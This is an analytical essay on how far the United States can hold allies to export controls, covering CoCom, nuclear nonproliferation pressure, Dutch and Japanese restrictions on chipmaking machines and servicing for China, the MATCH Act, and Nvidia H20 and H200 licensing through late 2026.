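In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg. The shipments took place between 1982 and 1984. The machines were on CoCom's export-control list, but Toshiba Machine exported them by describing them to the Japanese authorities as a simpler model. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before they arrived. When the sale became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred their parent companies from most US government contracts. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine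 and two of its employees and raised the penalties for illegal exports.

The United States penalised foreign firms in both 1982 and 1987. The allied governments sided with their firms in 1982, but the Japanese government sided with Washington in 1987. The best explanation is probably that Japan had agreed to control the machines and its exporter had deceived it, whereas the Europeans had never agreed to block the pipeline. But Japan also depended on the United States for its defence and as the market for a huge share of its exports, and two episodes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

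Michael Mastanduno's history of the group, *Economic Containment* (1992), attributes members' compliance mostly to consent. Mastanduno distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the rival's whole economy. The Europeans accepted a strategic embargo because they too feared Soviet forces. During the Korean War they went along with something closer to economic warfare, but in 1954 they got the lists of restricted goods cut sharply. Mastanduno blames much of the later laxity on the United States, which sought exceptions for itself while asking others for restraint.

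Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) combines case studies, including technology controls on the Soviet bloc, with a statistical analysis of 99 episodes of economic sanctions. Martin finds that other states are more likely to join sanctions when the leading state bears serious costs itself and when an international institution has called for them. The pipeline dispute fits the finding about costs. Reagan had lifted the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union in April 1981, so American farmers were selling to Moscow while he told European engineering firms to stop supplying the pipeline. The correlation doesn't establish causation, since leading states may accept high costs, and institutions may act, mainly when other states already support the cause.

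American power helped to build CoCom and tighten its enforcement, but the items that stayed under control for decades were mostly ones that the allies were willing to withhold. CoCom is therefore poor evidence that a hegemon can impose any list of controlled items it wants.

### Nuclear restraint, where dependence mattered more

Most of the nuclear cases concern states that wanted a bomb for themselves. They show whether a dominant state can make dependent states give up something valuable, but are only indirect evidence of whether it can make them give up exports. Washington had many tools, including alliances, arms transfers, troop deployments, economic sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation (Bell et al. 2023).

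In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy uses West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 to argue that reassuring allies, the usual explanation of how alliances prevent proliferation, may not be enough. West Germany had a formal treaty guarantee and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops as well as American nuclear weapons, but its leaders still wanted their own. An exposed ally can never be sure that its protector will stay. In Gerzhoy's account, West Germany gave up only when the United States threatened to withdraw its protection and promised to maintain it if West Germany complied. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the account convincing and repeats its finding that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

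The promise of protection matters as much as the threat of abandonment, because a state that expects to be abandoned either way has no reason to give in. Miller complains that Gerzhoy doesn't settle what makes the promise believable. Troops and consultation were supposed to make it believable, but German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force.

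In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear programmes, although sanctions have generally failed to stop programmes already under way. Congress had by then written the threat into law, so leaders could see it coming. Those who depended on the United States never started a programme, and those who went ahead were insulated regimes with little to lose, so sanctions were imposed on the states least likely to respond to them. Miller tests this with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

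The timing fits the view that American threats deterred countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. But in a 2019 roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues on Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia Macdonald notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began restricting the market in the 1970s, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of American threats.

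In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat of sanctions can halt an existing nuclear weapons programme if the state depends on the one making the threat and had underestimated the risk. West Germany seems to contradict Miller, since it was already seeking the bomb when pressure stopped it, but it may also meet these conditions. It may have underestimated the risk because the United States had no reputation for enforcing nonproliferation until the 1970s.

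Pakistan also shows how quickly the United States could lose credibility. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". Hal Brands quotes the remark in his review for a forum by Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*.

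If Miller's logic also applies to chips, counting American penalties against suppliers will tell us little about whether American threats work, because successful threats don't have to be carried out. American promises look weaker than the threats. Miller (2019) recommends giving states prompt and meaningful relief from sanctions once they strike a bargain, but a supplier that matches American chip rules gets no such relief if Washington tightens them again the next year.

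#### One enforcer or two?

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the United States colluded with the Soviet Union to enforce nuclear restraint. If the United States had let its allies build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies. So they enforced a general ban together, like a cartel. They were able to coerce a few holdouts only because most states voluntarily accepted the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Coe and Vaynman support this with the history of the NPT negotiations and a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty.

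The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum as Brands, thinks the theory gives too little weight to the wider Cold War. Once the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear strength, both sides needed to stabilise Europe, and Moscow was especially worried about a German bomb. Nuti disputes the theory's explanation of why the superpowers cooperated, but he agrees that they did. With chips, the target is the other great power, China. A government under American pressure can look to China as a customer, whereas a would-be nuclear state in 1970 often faced two superpowers that both wanted it to stop. The nuclear record therefore probably overstates what the United States can do alone.

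#### States that sell

The closest nuclear parallel to a chip supplier is a state that exports sensitive nuclear technology. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) analyses exports of bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from 1951 to 2000. States were more likely to provide these when they could not project military power over the recipient, when they shared an enemy with it, and when they did not depend on a superpower for protection. Commercial motives explained much less. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a study of civilian nuclear cooperation, also finds that alliances and shared enemies make a deal more likely and military conflict makes it less likely.

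By Kroenig's reasoning, the Netherlands has less to fear from selling to China than Japan does, because it has no military position in East Asia to lose. But the Netherlands depends on American protection, which gives it a reason not to sell.

Dependence did not always stop nuclear exports, though. In 1975 West Germany, which had forgone nuclear weapons under American pressure, agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear fuel cycle, including plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The Carter administration pressed for the deal to be cancelled. West Germany kept the contract but said it would export no more plutonium-separation plants. One case doesn't overturn Kroenig's pattern, but it suggests that a government may forgo nuclear weapons under pressure and still refuse to cancel a large export order for its industry.

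Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that states kept joining nonproliferation agreements mainly because the United States spent decades pushing them to, first with diplomacy and, where that failed, with inducements and pressure. States closely tied to the American-led order tended to join sooner. In a roundtable on the book, Amadae, Miller and colleagues report its warning that the regime could collapse as American dominance declines. Keohane's reasoning suggests the regime would survive. No one has been able to test which is right, because the United States has been a leading nuclear power for as long as the Nonproliferation Treaty has existed.

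### Where the leverage runs out

A threat to cut off technology has little effect on a state that hardly uses it. Coercion can also reduce a state's dependence, because it gives everyone a reason to find substitutes. Farrell and Newman give the example of Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, which led Germany to try to develop wireless. After Washington tightened its controls on commercial satellites in 1999, a European manufacturer began selling satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts and that Chinese rockets could launch. A rule that covers foreign machines containing even one American chip gives toolmakers a similar incentive, although they would find American technology much harder to avoid.

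Some partners control a chokepoint of their own. TSMC needs ASML's machines to make the chips that Nvidia designs, so an American attempt to cripple ASML would also damage the American AI industry. The Dutch government knows this and can discount the threat, which gives it bargaining power that most of the states in Miller's data lacked.

The restricted state can also punish those who comply. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals needed for chipmaking machines and many other products. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, which closely resembled the American rule. It suspended them for a year after a truce with Washington. If retaliation lowers a compliant supplier's payoff by 1 point a year, and China spares suppliers that secretly sell to it, the required chance of detection under an American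 threat rises from 11 percent to about 19. Without that threat, R falls to 5, the same as P, and no chance of detection is high enough. If Washington kept the threat and also compensated the supplier for the lost point, the required chance would fall only to about 14 percent, because a supplier selling secretly would receive the compensation without having suffered the retaliation.

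## The Netherlands and Japan: restricting chipmaking machines for China

Since 2019, three years before the broad American controls, the Netherlands has refused to let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified intelligence about the danger of China acquiring EUV, according to CSIS's survey of allied export law (Allen and Goldston 2025). The government didn't need a new law because the Wassenaar Arrangement's list already covered lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. ASML therefore had to apply for an export licence, and the government only had to withhold it.

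In an internal memo from October 2020, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The ministry also noted that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had appealed to the Netherlands not to export EUV technology. The memo doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

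### The understanding of January 2023

The American rules of October 2022 sorted chipmaking machines into two groups, as CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains. The first contained 11 types of machine that are useful only for making advanced chips. American firms needed a licence to send one anywhere in China, and the Commerce Department would normally refuse it if the buyer was a Chinese company. The second contained the many machines that factories use for both older and newer chips. Firms could still sell these to China, except to factories that made advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, therefore lost access to both groups for its 14-nanometre lines but could still buy from the second group for its 28-nanometre lines, which make an older generation of chip. The rules also covered components and expert help.

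Washington acted before its allies because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because American officials wanted to show that they weren't asking allies to bear costs that the United States wouldn't bear itself. The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would backfill, meaning develop substitutes for the American machines and take over the Chinese market. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

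In late January 2023 the three governments reached an agreement. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments still had details to settle. The governments kept the terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. CSIS's sources confirmed that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their firms from backfilling. CSIS inferred the rest from American policy and Dutch law. It judged that the lithography restrictions most likely covered EUV machines and immersion machines, which are the most capable DUV machines. It thought the understanding might also restrict technical advice about the machines, but called this speculative.

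In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, who had once run export administration at the Commerce Department, told a Senate committee that the understanding would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. He said it also would not bar sales to named companies, as the United States does through its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods, and had no controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking machines. Wolf was no longer in government, so his testimony doesn't prove what the terms were. But if he was right, the two governments never promised to restrict servicing, and their failure to do so since is neither defection nor under-implementation.

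### What the two governments adopted

Both governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch rules in September, and Chinese firms stockpiled equipment in the meantime. According to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. A government can keep its promise to pass a rule and still let the rival buy much of what it needs before the rule takes effect.

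The 23 types of equipment that Japan restricts include machines for lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The Dutch government extended its controls to less advanced DUV machines in September 2024 and to measuring and testing equipment in April 2025. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, said she had made the 2024 decision "for reasons of security".

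Both governments imposed these controls under existing law. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, which falls just outside the Wassenaar definition, and Russia could veto any change to that definition. The Dutch government instead used Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods on public security grounds. Japan used its 1949 foreign trade law.

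Even so, in 2025 the two countries restricted less than the United States did. The table combines CSIS's survey with McGuire's *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), congressional testimony by a former official who helped develop the American controls and wants allies to match them.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced machines | Licence for all of China, normally refused | Licence, judged case by case; no EUV for China | Licence for 23 types, with no presumption of refusal |
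| Other machines for advanced Chinese factories | All blocked | Some restricted | Some restricted |
| Named companies | Entity List | No published list | List limited to weapons-related and some military buyers |
| Servicing at advanced factories | American firms have stopped | Largely unrestricted | Largely unrestricted |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of them | Only those designed for controlled machines | Only those designed for controlled machines |
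| Machines made abroad | Foreign Direct Product Rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The first row is less certain than it looks, because the Dutch rules don't name China and officials decide how strictly to apply the licence requirement. The Dutch government could start refusing every application to export to China without publishing anything. CSIS finds that the allies have no true China-wide controls, while McGuire considers their controls on the most advanced machines aligned with the American ones. Both may be right if CSIS is describing the wording of the rules and McGuire is describing their effect.

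The last row matters because companies can move production. In 2019 Japan began requiring licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms then shifted production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal because Japan had no rule for goods that its firms made abroad.

### What five toolmakers told Congress

The most detailed figures on the sales these rules allow come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that investigates threats from the Chinese Communist Party. During an 11-month investigation, the committee asked five companies for their sales records: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. All five cooperated. Together they hold an estimated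 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The records covered fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025.

The five companies sold China about $38 billion of equipment and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. China's share of their total sales rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent. The committee did not look for illegal sales or claim to have found any. Some of the companies said sales rose because other customers had cut their orders in 2023, so they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022.

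The committee then separated out sales to Chinese firms that were already on one of three US government lists when they bought the equipment: the Entity List, a Treasury list that restricts American investment, and a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The shares in the table are approximate because the totals for China are McGuire's rounded figures.

| | All sales to China, 2024 | Sales to firms already on a US list | Share |
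|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research | over $20 billion | $0.79 billion | under 4% |
| ASML | over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion | about 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion | about 21% |

The American firms sold more to China overall, but much less of it went to firms on the Entity List. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their combined sales to listed firms between 2022 and 2024. One would expect this, because an American company usually needs a licence to supply a listed firm, while a Dutch or Japanese company usually doesn't.

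The gap nearly disappears, however, if one counts every firm that Washington had listed by February 2025, even those listed after the sale. These firms accounted for 20 percent of KLA's and Lam's combined worldwide sales in 2024, and 19 percent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. Applied Materials' figures weren't comparable. American firms had been selling heavily to companies that Washington had not yet listed. The committee suspects that Lam moved about $900 million of sales away from listed firms between 2023 and 2024, and sold even more to other firms that were taking over the same role.

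The report's main text gives a 56 percent fall in the American firms' sales to already listed buyers between 2022 and 2024, but an endnote gives a 16 percent rise. The comparison for 2024 doesn't depend on which figure is right.

None of this shows that the Netherlands or Japan broke a promise. American lists don't generally bind Dutch or Japanese firms, and according to Wolf, the two governments never agreed to adopt them. The promise not to backfill is more relevant, but the published figures don't show which machines the listed firms bought. Most of ASML's sales can't have been backfilling, because no American company competes with it in lithography. Tokyo Electron does compete with American firms, so some of its $1.23 billion may have been. McGuire says allied firms have backfilled at several advanced factories and cites the committee's figures, but those figures aren't detailed enough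 to establish that. The committee recommended that the secretary of state assess whether the two countries were complying with their existing arrangements, which suggests it hadn't settled the question.

Outside researchers also have to take the numbers on trust, because the committee has kept the underlying documents on file. The committee itself assumed that the companies' data were accurate. A congressional investigation can obtain sales records that no scholar could, but the committee was also arguing for tighter controls.

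The US government hadn't cut off all the listed firms itself. One toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 for licences to supply SMIC or its listed affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The committee thinks the approved exports were very unlikely to include advanced equipment.

ASML's sales by model come closest to a direct measure of Dutch compliance. In late 2023 the Netherlands restricted exports of the three most advanced immersion machines to China. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, then fell to zero. Orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China bought 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022. McGuire puts China's 2024 purchases at 90 machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

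The Dutch government therefore seems to have enforced its rule. But Chinese factories can also use the NXT:1980i, though much less efficiently, to make 7-nanometre chips, which are advanced enough for AI. ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export this model too since September 2024, but McGuire reports that the Netherlands was still permitting such exports a year later.

### The MATCH Act

Senators from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate bill would give the administration 150 days to negotiate comparable restrictions with allied governments, and up to 90 more under certain conditions. If the talks failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The restrictions would cover immersion machines,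 as well as repairs, software updates and other technical services at designated Chinese factories, and Commerce would have a policy of refusing licences for them.

Ordering the Commerce Department to act would make the American threat more credible, much as Congress's decision to write nuclear sanctions into law did. But the order would apply only once diplomatic efforts had ended and further delay would materially undermine American security. This condition might give a president as much discretion as the exception in the Battle Act did.

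Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential, because that is easier than passing it alone. The chairmen of three House committees called for this on 12 November, and on 25 November a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said she expected it to happen. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that day that his government was focused on stopping the bill.

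The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June but remained opposed to the bill. In November, the government told POLITICO that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the government wants to keep control of its export decisions and judge licences case by case. It also fears that the bill would push China to develop its own machines faster.

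The German objections in the IO+ article come from Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, not from the German government. Lange and a Dutch colleague, Bart Groothuis, complain that enforcement is selective because Nvidia still sells some AI chips to China. CSIS cites a March 2024 Bloomberg report that the German government was hesitant to act when American officials asked it to stop Carl Zeiss, the sole supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors, from shipping certain optical components to China.

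ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. (IO+ gives 33 percent for 2025, perhaps because it counts only machines, not servicing.) The bill would still put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Stockpiling may explain part of the fall in China's share. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them at first. A ban on servicing would affect Chinese factories sooner, because without ASML's engineers they would start producing fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months.

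### Why both countries still allow servicing

McGuire reported in November 2025 that allied firms still had staff on site at advanced Chinese factories, including those of SMIC and Huawei. American and allied policy differ most clearly on this on-site work, and the possible explanations for allied behaviour lead to different predictions about it.

Legal limits may explain a delay of months in restricting servicing, but they are a poor explanation for one of more than three years. CSIS finds that the Dutch and Japanese governments control services only when the work would contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The American rule had the same basis, because Commerce declared in October 2022 that helping China make advanced chips could support such weapons. The allies have not adopted this reading. CSIS's 2023 analysis of the understanding noted that China uses supercomputers to develop nuclear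 weapons and missiles, and that Washington's emphasis on this reminded the Dutch that EU law already let them control exports on those grounds. A government that accepted the argument could probably restrict servicing under its existing law too. Either government could also have asked its parliament for a new law at any time since 2023.

The Dutch government may have used some of its power over servicing. Allen and Goldston report an allegation that it declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines already in China and supply spare parts for them. If so, the refusal can't have covered everything, since McGuire later found allied engineers still at work, and ASML would have much less to fear from a servicing ban if it had already stopped servicing the machines.

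ASML's commercial interest fits the pattern better. In 2022, then chief executive Peter Wennink said that shutting China out would not change the company's outlook for 2030 much, because customers would build their factories elsewhere. That reasoning doesn't apply to machines already in China, which ASML can only service there. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. ASML opposes the ban and so has reason to give a high estimate, but even half that loss would be large. Commercial interest also fits the 2023 rule, which left ASML free to sell China a slightly older machine in much greater numbers. It doesn't explain why the Dutch government gave up the Chinese market for EUV machines in 2019.

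Fear of Chinese retaliation would also lead the two governments to leave servicing alone, because Chinese factories would notice at once if the engineers stopped coming. It explains better than commercial interest why the governments kept the understanding secret and why the Dutch rules don't mention China. A government that fears retaliation should prefer restrictions it doesn't have to announce, whereas protecting ASML's revenue would be a reason to avoid restrictions altogether. The alleged refusal to renew ASML's servicing licence would fit with fear of retaliation, but nobody has confirmed the refusal.

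The Netherlands and Japan block sales of the newest chipmaking machines to China, but McGuire describes the same gap in both countries' rules, which still allow servicing of older machines. If the two governments saw the same threat as Washington, they would probably restrict servicing, because an engineer who keeps a 7-nanometre line running helps the Chinese military about as much as a new machine would. Both countries have some fear of China. In 2023 the Dutch intelligence service called it the greatest threat to the country's economic security, and Japan has more to fear from Chinese forces than the Netherlands does. They may mainly fear what China could make in future, which would explain the gap. Japan may also have more to fear from Chinese retaliation, which would cancel out its greater fear of Chinese forces. There is too little public evidence about Japan's motives to tell.

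American leverage is harder to judge because Washington has not used much of it. After what McGuire calls many years of negotiations, Washington still had not persuaded the allies to restrict servicing. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the Foreign Direct Product Rule even though neither had matched American limits on servicing. Requests were not enough, and it is unclear whether a serious threat would be.

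The MATCH Act would make that threat. If Congress passed it and the Netherlands and Japan restricted servicing before the deadline, leverage would be the natural explanation, since the commercial cost, the law and China's likely response would be much the same as before. Even then, the two governments would be giving up little, because the American rule would apply if they refused.

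## When the dominant state relaxes its own restrictions

American pressure can hold allies to an agreement only while the American government wants to deny China the technology. The United States gives up sales by restricting exports, just as its allies do, and its companies lobby to win those sales back. The government can also gain from making exceptions, either to please a friendly country or to win a concession from China in another dispute. No other country can pressure the United States to keep its controls the way the United States can pressure the Netherlands with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. China can retaliate, but it does so to weaken the controls.

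An exception also gives other suppliers less reason to comply. It lowers R, the value of honouring the agreement in the repeated game, because the rival gets stronger even if they hold back. It may raise P, their payoff after punishment, because they may doubt that Washington would punish them for supplying a country it supplies itself. In the earlier example (T = 10, R = 6, P = 2, d = 0.9), an American threat cut the yearly chance of detection needed to deter a supplier to 11 percent. If American sales reduce R to 5, the required chance rises to about 19 percent. If the supplier also expects Washington to carry out its threat only half the time, so that P averages 3.5, the required chance rises to 37 percent.

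### The AI Diffusion Framework

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a plan for deciding how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the framework introduced a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into tiers. Companies could ship fairly freely to 18 close allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred. Most of the rest got a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips, which a government could double by agreeing to align its export controls and security rules with those of the US.

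The framework also contained the first American control on model weights. It covered the most capable closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. CSIS notes that it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to these models, so a company that trained one abroad on chips made with American technology could have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country.

Allied governments and American AI companies objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce formally repealed it in November 2026 as part of a rule on data centres, writing that the framework "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*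 (2026).

The older licence requirements for China stayed in force, so dropping the framework was not a concession to China. Many allies welcomed the decision. But it removed the offer of a bigger quota for compliance before any government could claim one. A government that had started rewriting its export law to qualify would have gained nothing by the summer. The decision also ended the control on model weights.

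The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of the controls, predicted a new worldwide licensing system backed by bilateral agreements. The November 2026 rule covers only certain countries and data centres. Its limit for data centres that serve Chinese companies is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H200 chips.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers to comply with the American export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales, and Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

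By then Beijing was telling Chinese technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's earnings call, puts H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 at only about $50 million. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to the transcript of the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) points out the oddity that the older and weaker H100 was still under export controls at the time.

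The Commerce Department published the terms in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips had to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tested them and the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

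By May, the Commerce Department had approved ten Chinese buyers, with a limit of 75,000 chips, apparently for each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. ByteDance and Tencent had taken the first deliveries by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

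In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter to 25 October. It said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

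These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, yet an eight-chip H200 server was selling for about $900,000 on China's unofficial market. Either Nvidia didn't record most of the stockpile as sales that quarter, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

Beijing therefore did more than Washington to limit what China received. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). An ally that cares only about Chinese capabilities might conclude that the American exception did limited damage, but one judging Washington's commitment will look at what it was willing to license. By that measure Washington relaxed its restrictions a great deal, although it never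 approved Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for China.

### Machines and the truce with China

The United States has not loosened its controls on chipmaking equipment, but they have fallen behind the industry. The Commerce Department updated them every year from 2022, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds no substantive update since December 2024. The November 2026 rule mainly concerns chips and the data centres that use them.

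Commerce did write one rule that would have affected equipment sales, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. It would have extended Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, making it harder for a listed Chinese chipmaker to buy machines through another part of its group. Washington suspended the rule in November 2025 in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earths. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

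This creates a different problem for allies than the H200 sales did. It suggests that American controls are open to negotiation with China, so an ally that accepts losses to match a control may later see Washington trade that control away in a deal that gives the ally nothing. Many European governments already fear that the Trump administration is trying to strike its own preferential deals with China at their expense, according to Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*.

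US policy on export controls is not always consistent. Commerce's export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule tightened controls on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad in the same year that Commerce licensed the sale of H200s to them in China. The MATCH Act would make controls on chipmaking equipment more predictable, because it would stop future presidents from loosening them on their own.

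### The case for selling

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 decision in July 2025 by saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Programmers who build their systems around Nvidia's chips and software are slow to switch, which leaves Chinese rivals such as Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve their own chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials reasoned the same way about the H200, concluding that selling it while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for technological independence without giving up the American lead.

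The other argument is financial. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Cairo Review essay estimates, without giving a breakdown, that disruption from the controls has cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. It predicts that smaller research budgets will hold them back for a decade. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

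Critics doubt that China will let itself become dependent on American chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee that investigated the toolmakers, warned in December 2025 that China would copy Nvidia's technology and then try to drive the company out of business. Beijing's behaviour since then mostly supports the critics. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow limited H200 purchases for training AI models, where Chinese chips are weakest, while steering companies towards Chinese chips for running finished models. If so, the H200 helps Chinese AI developers without taking much business from Huawei. Defenders of the sales can reply that Beijing wouldn't ration the chips unless it feared dependence too. But Washington gains little leverage if China can avoid becoming dependent.

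Nvidia's accounts weaken the research argument in its own case. Its revenue more than doubled to $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre chips to China. It then sold $2.4 billion there, about 2 percent of that forecast. The argument is stronger for toolmakers, which have relied on China for a much larger share of their sales.

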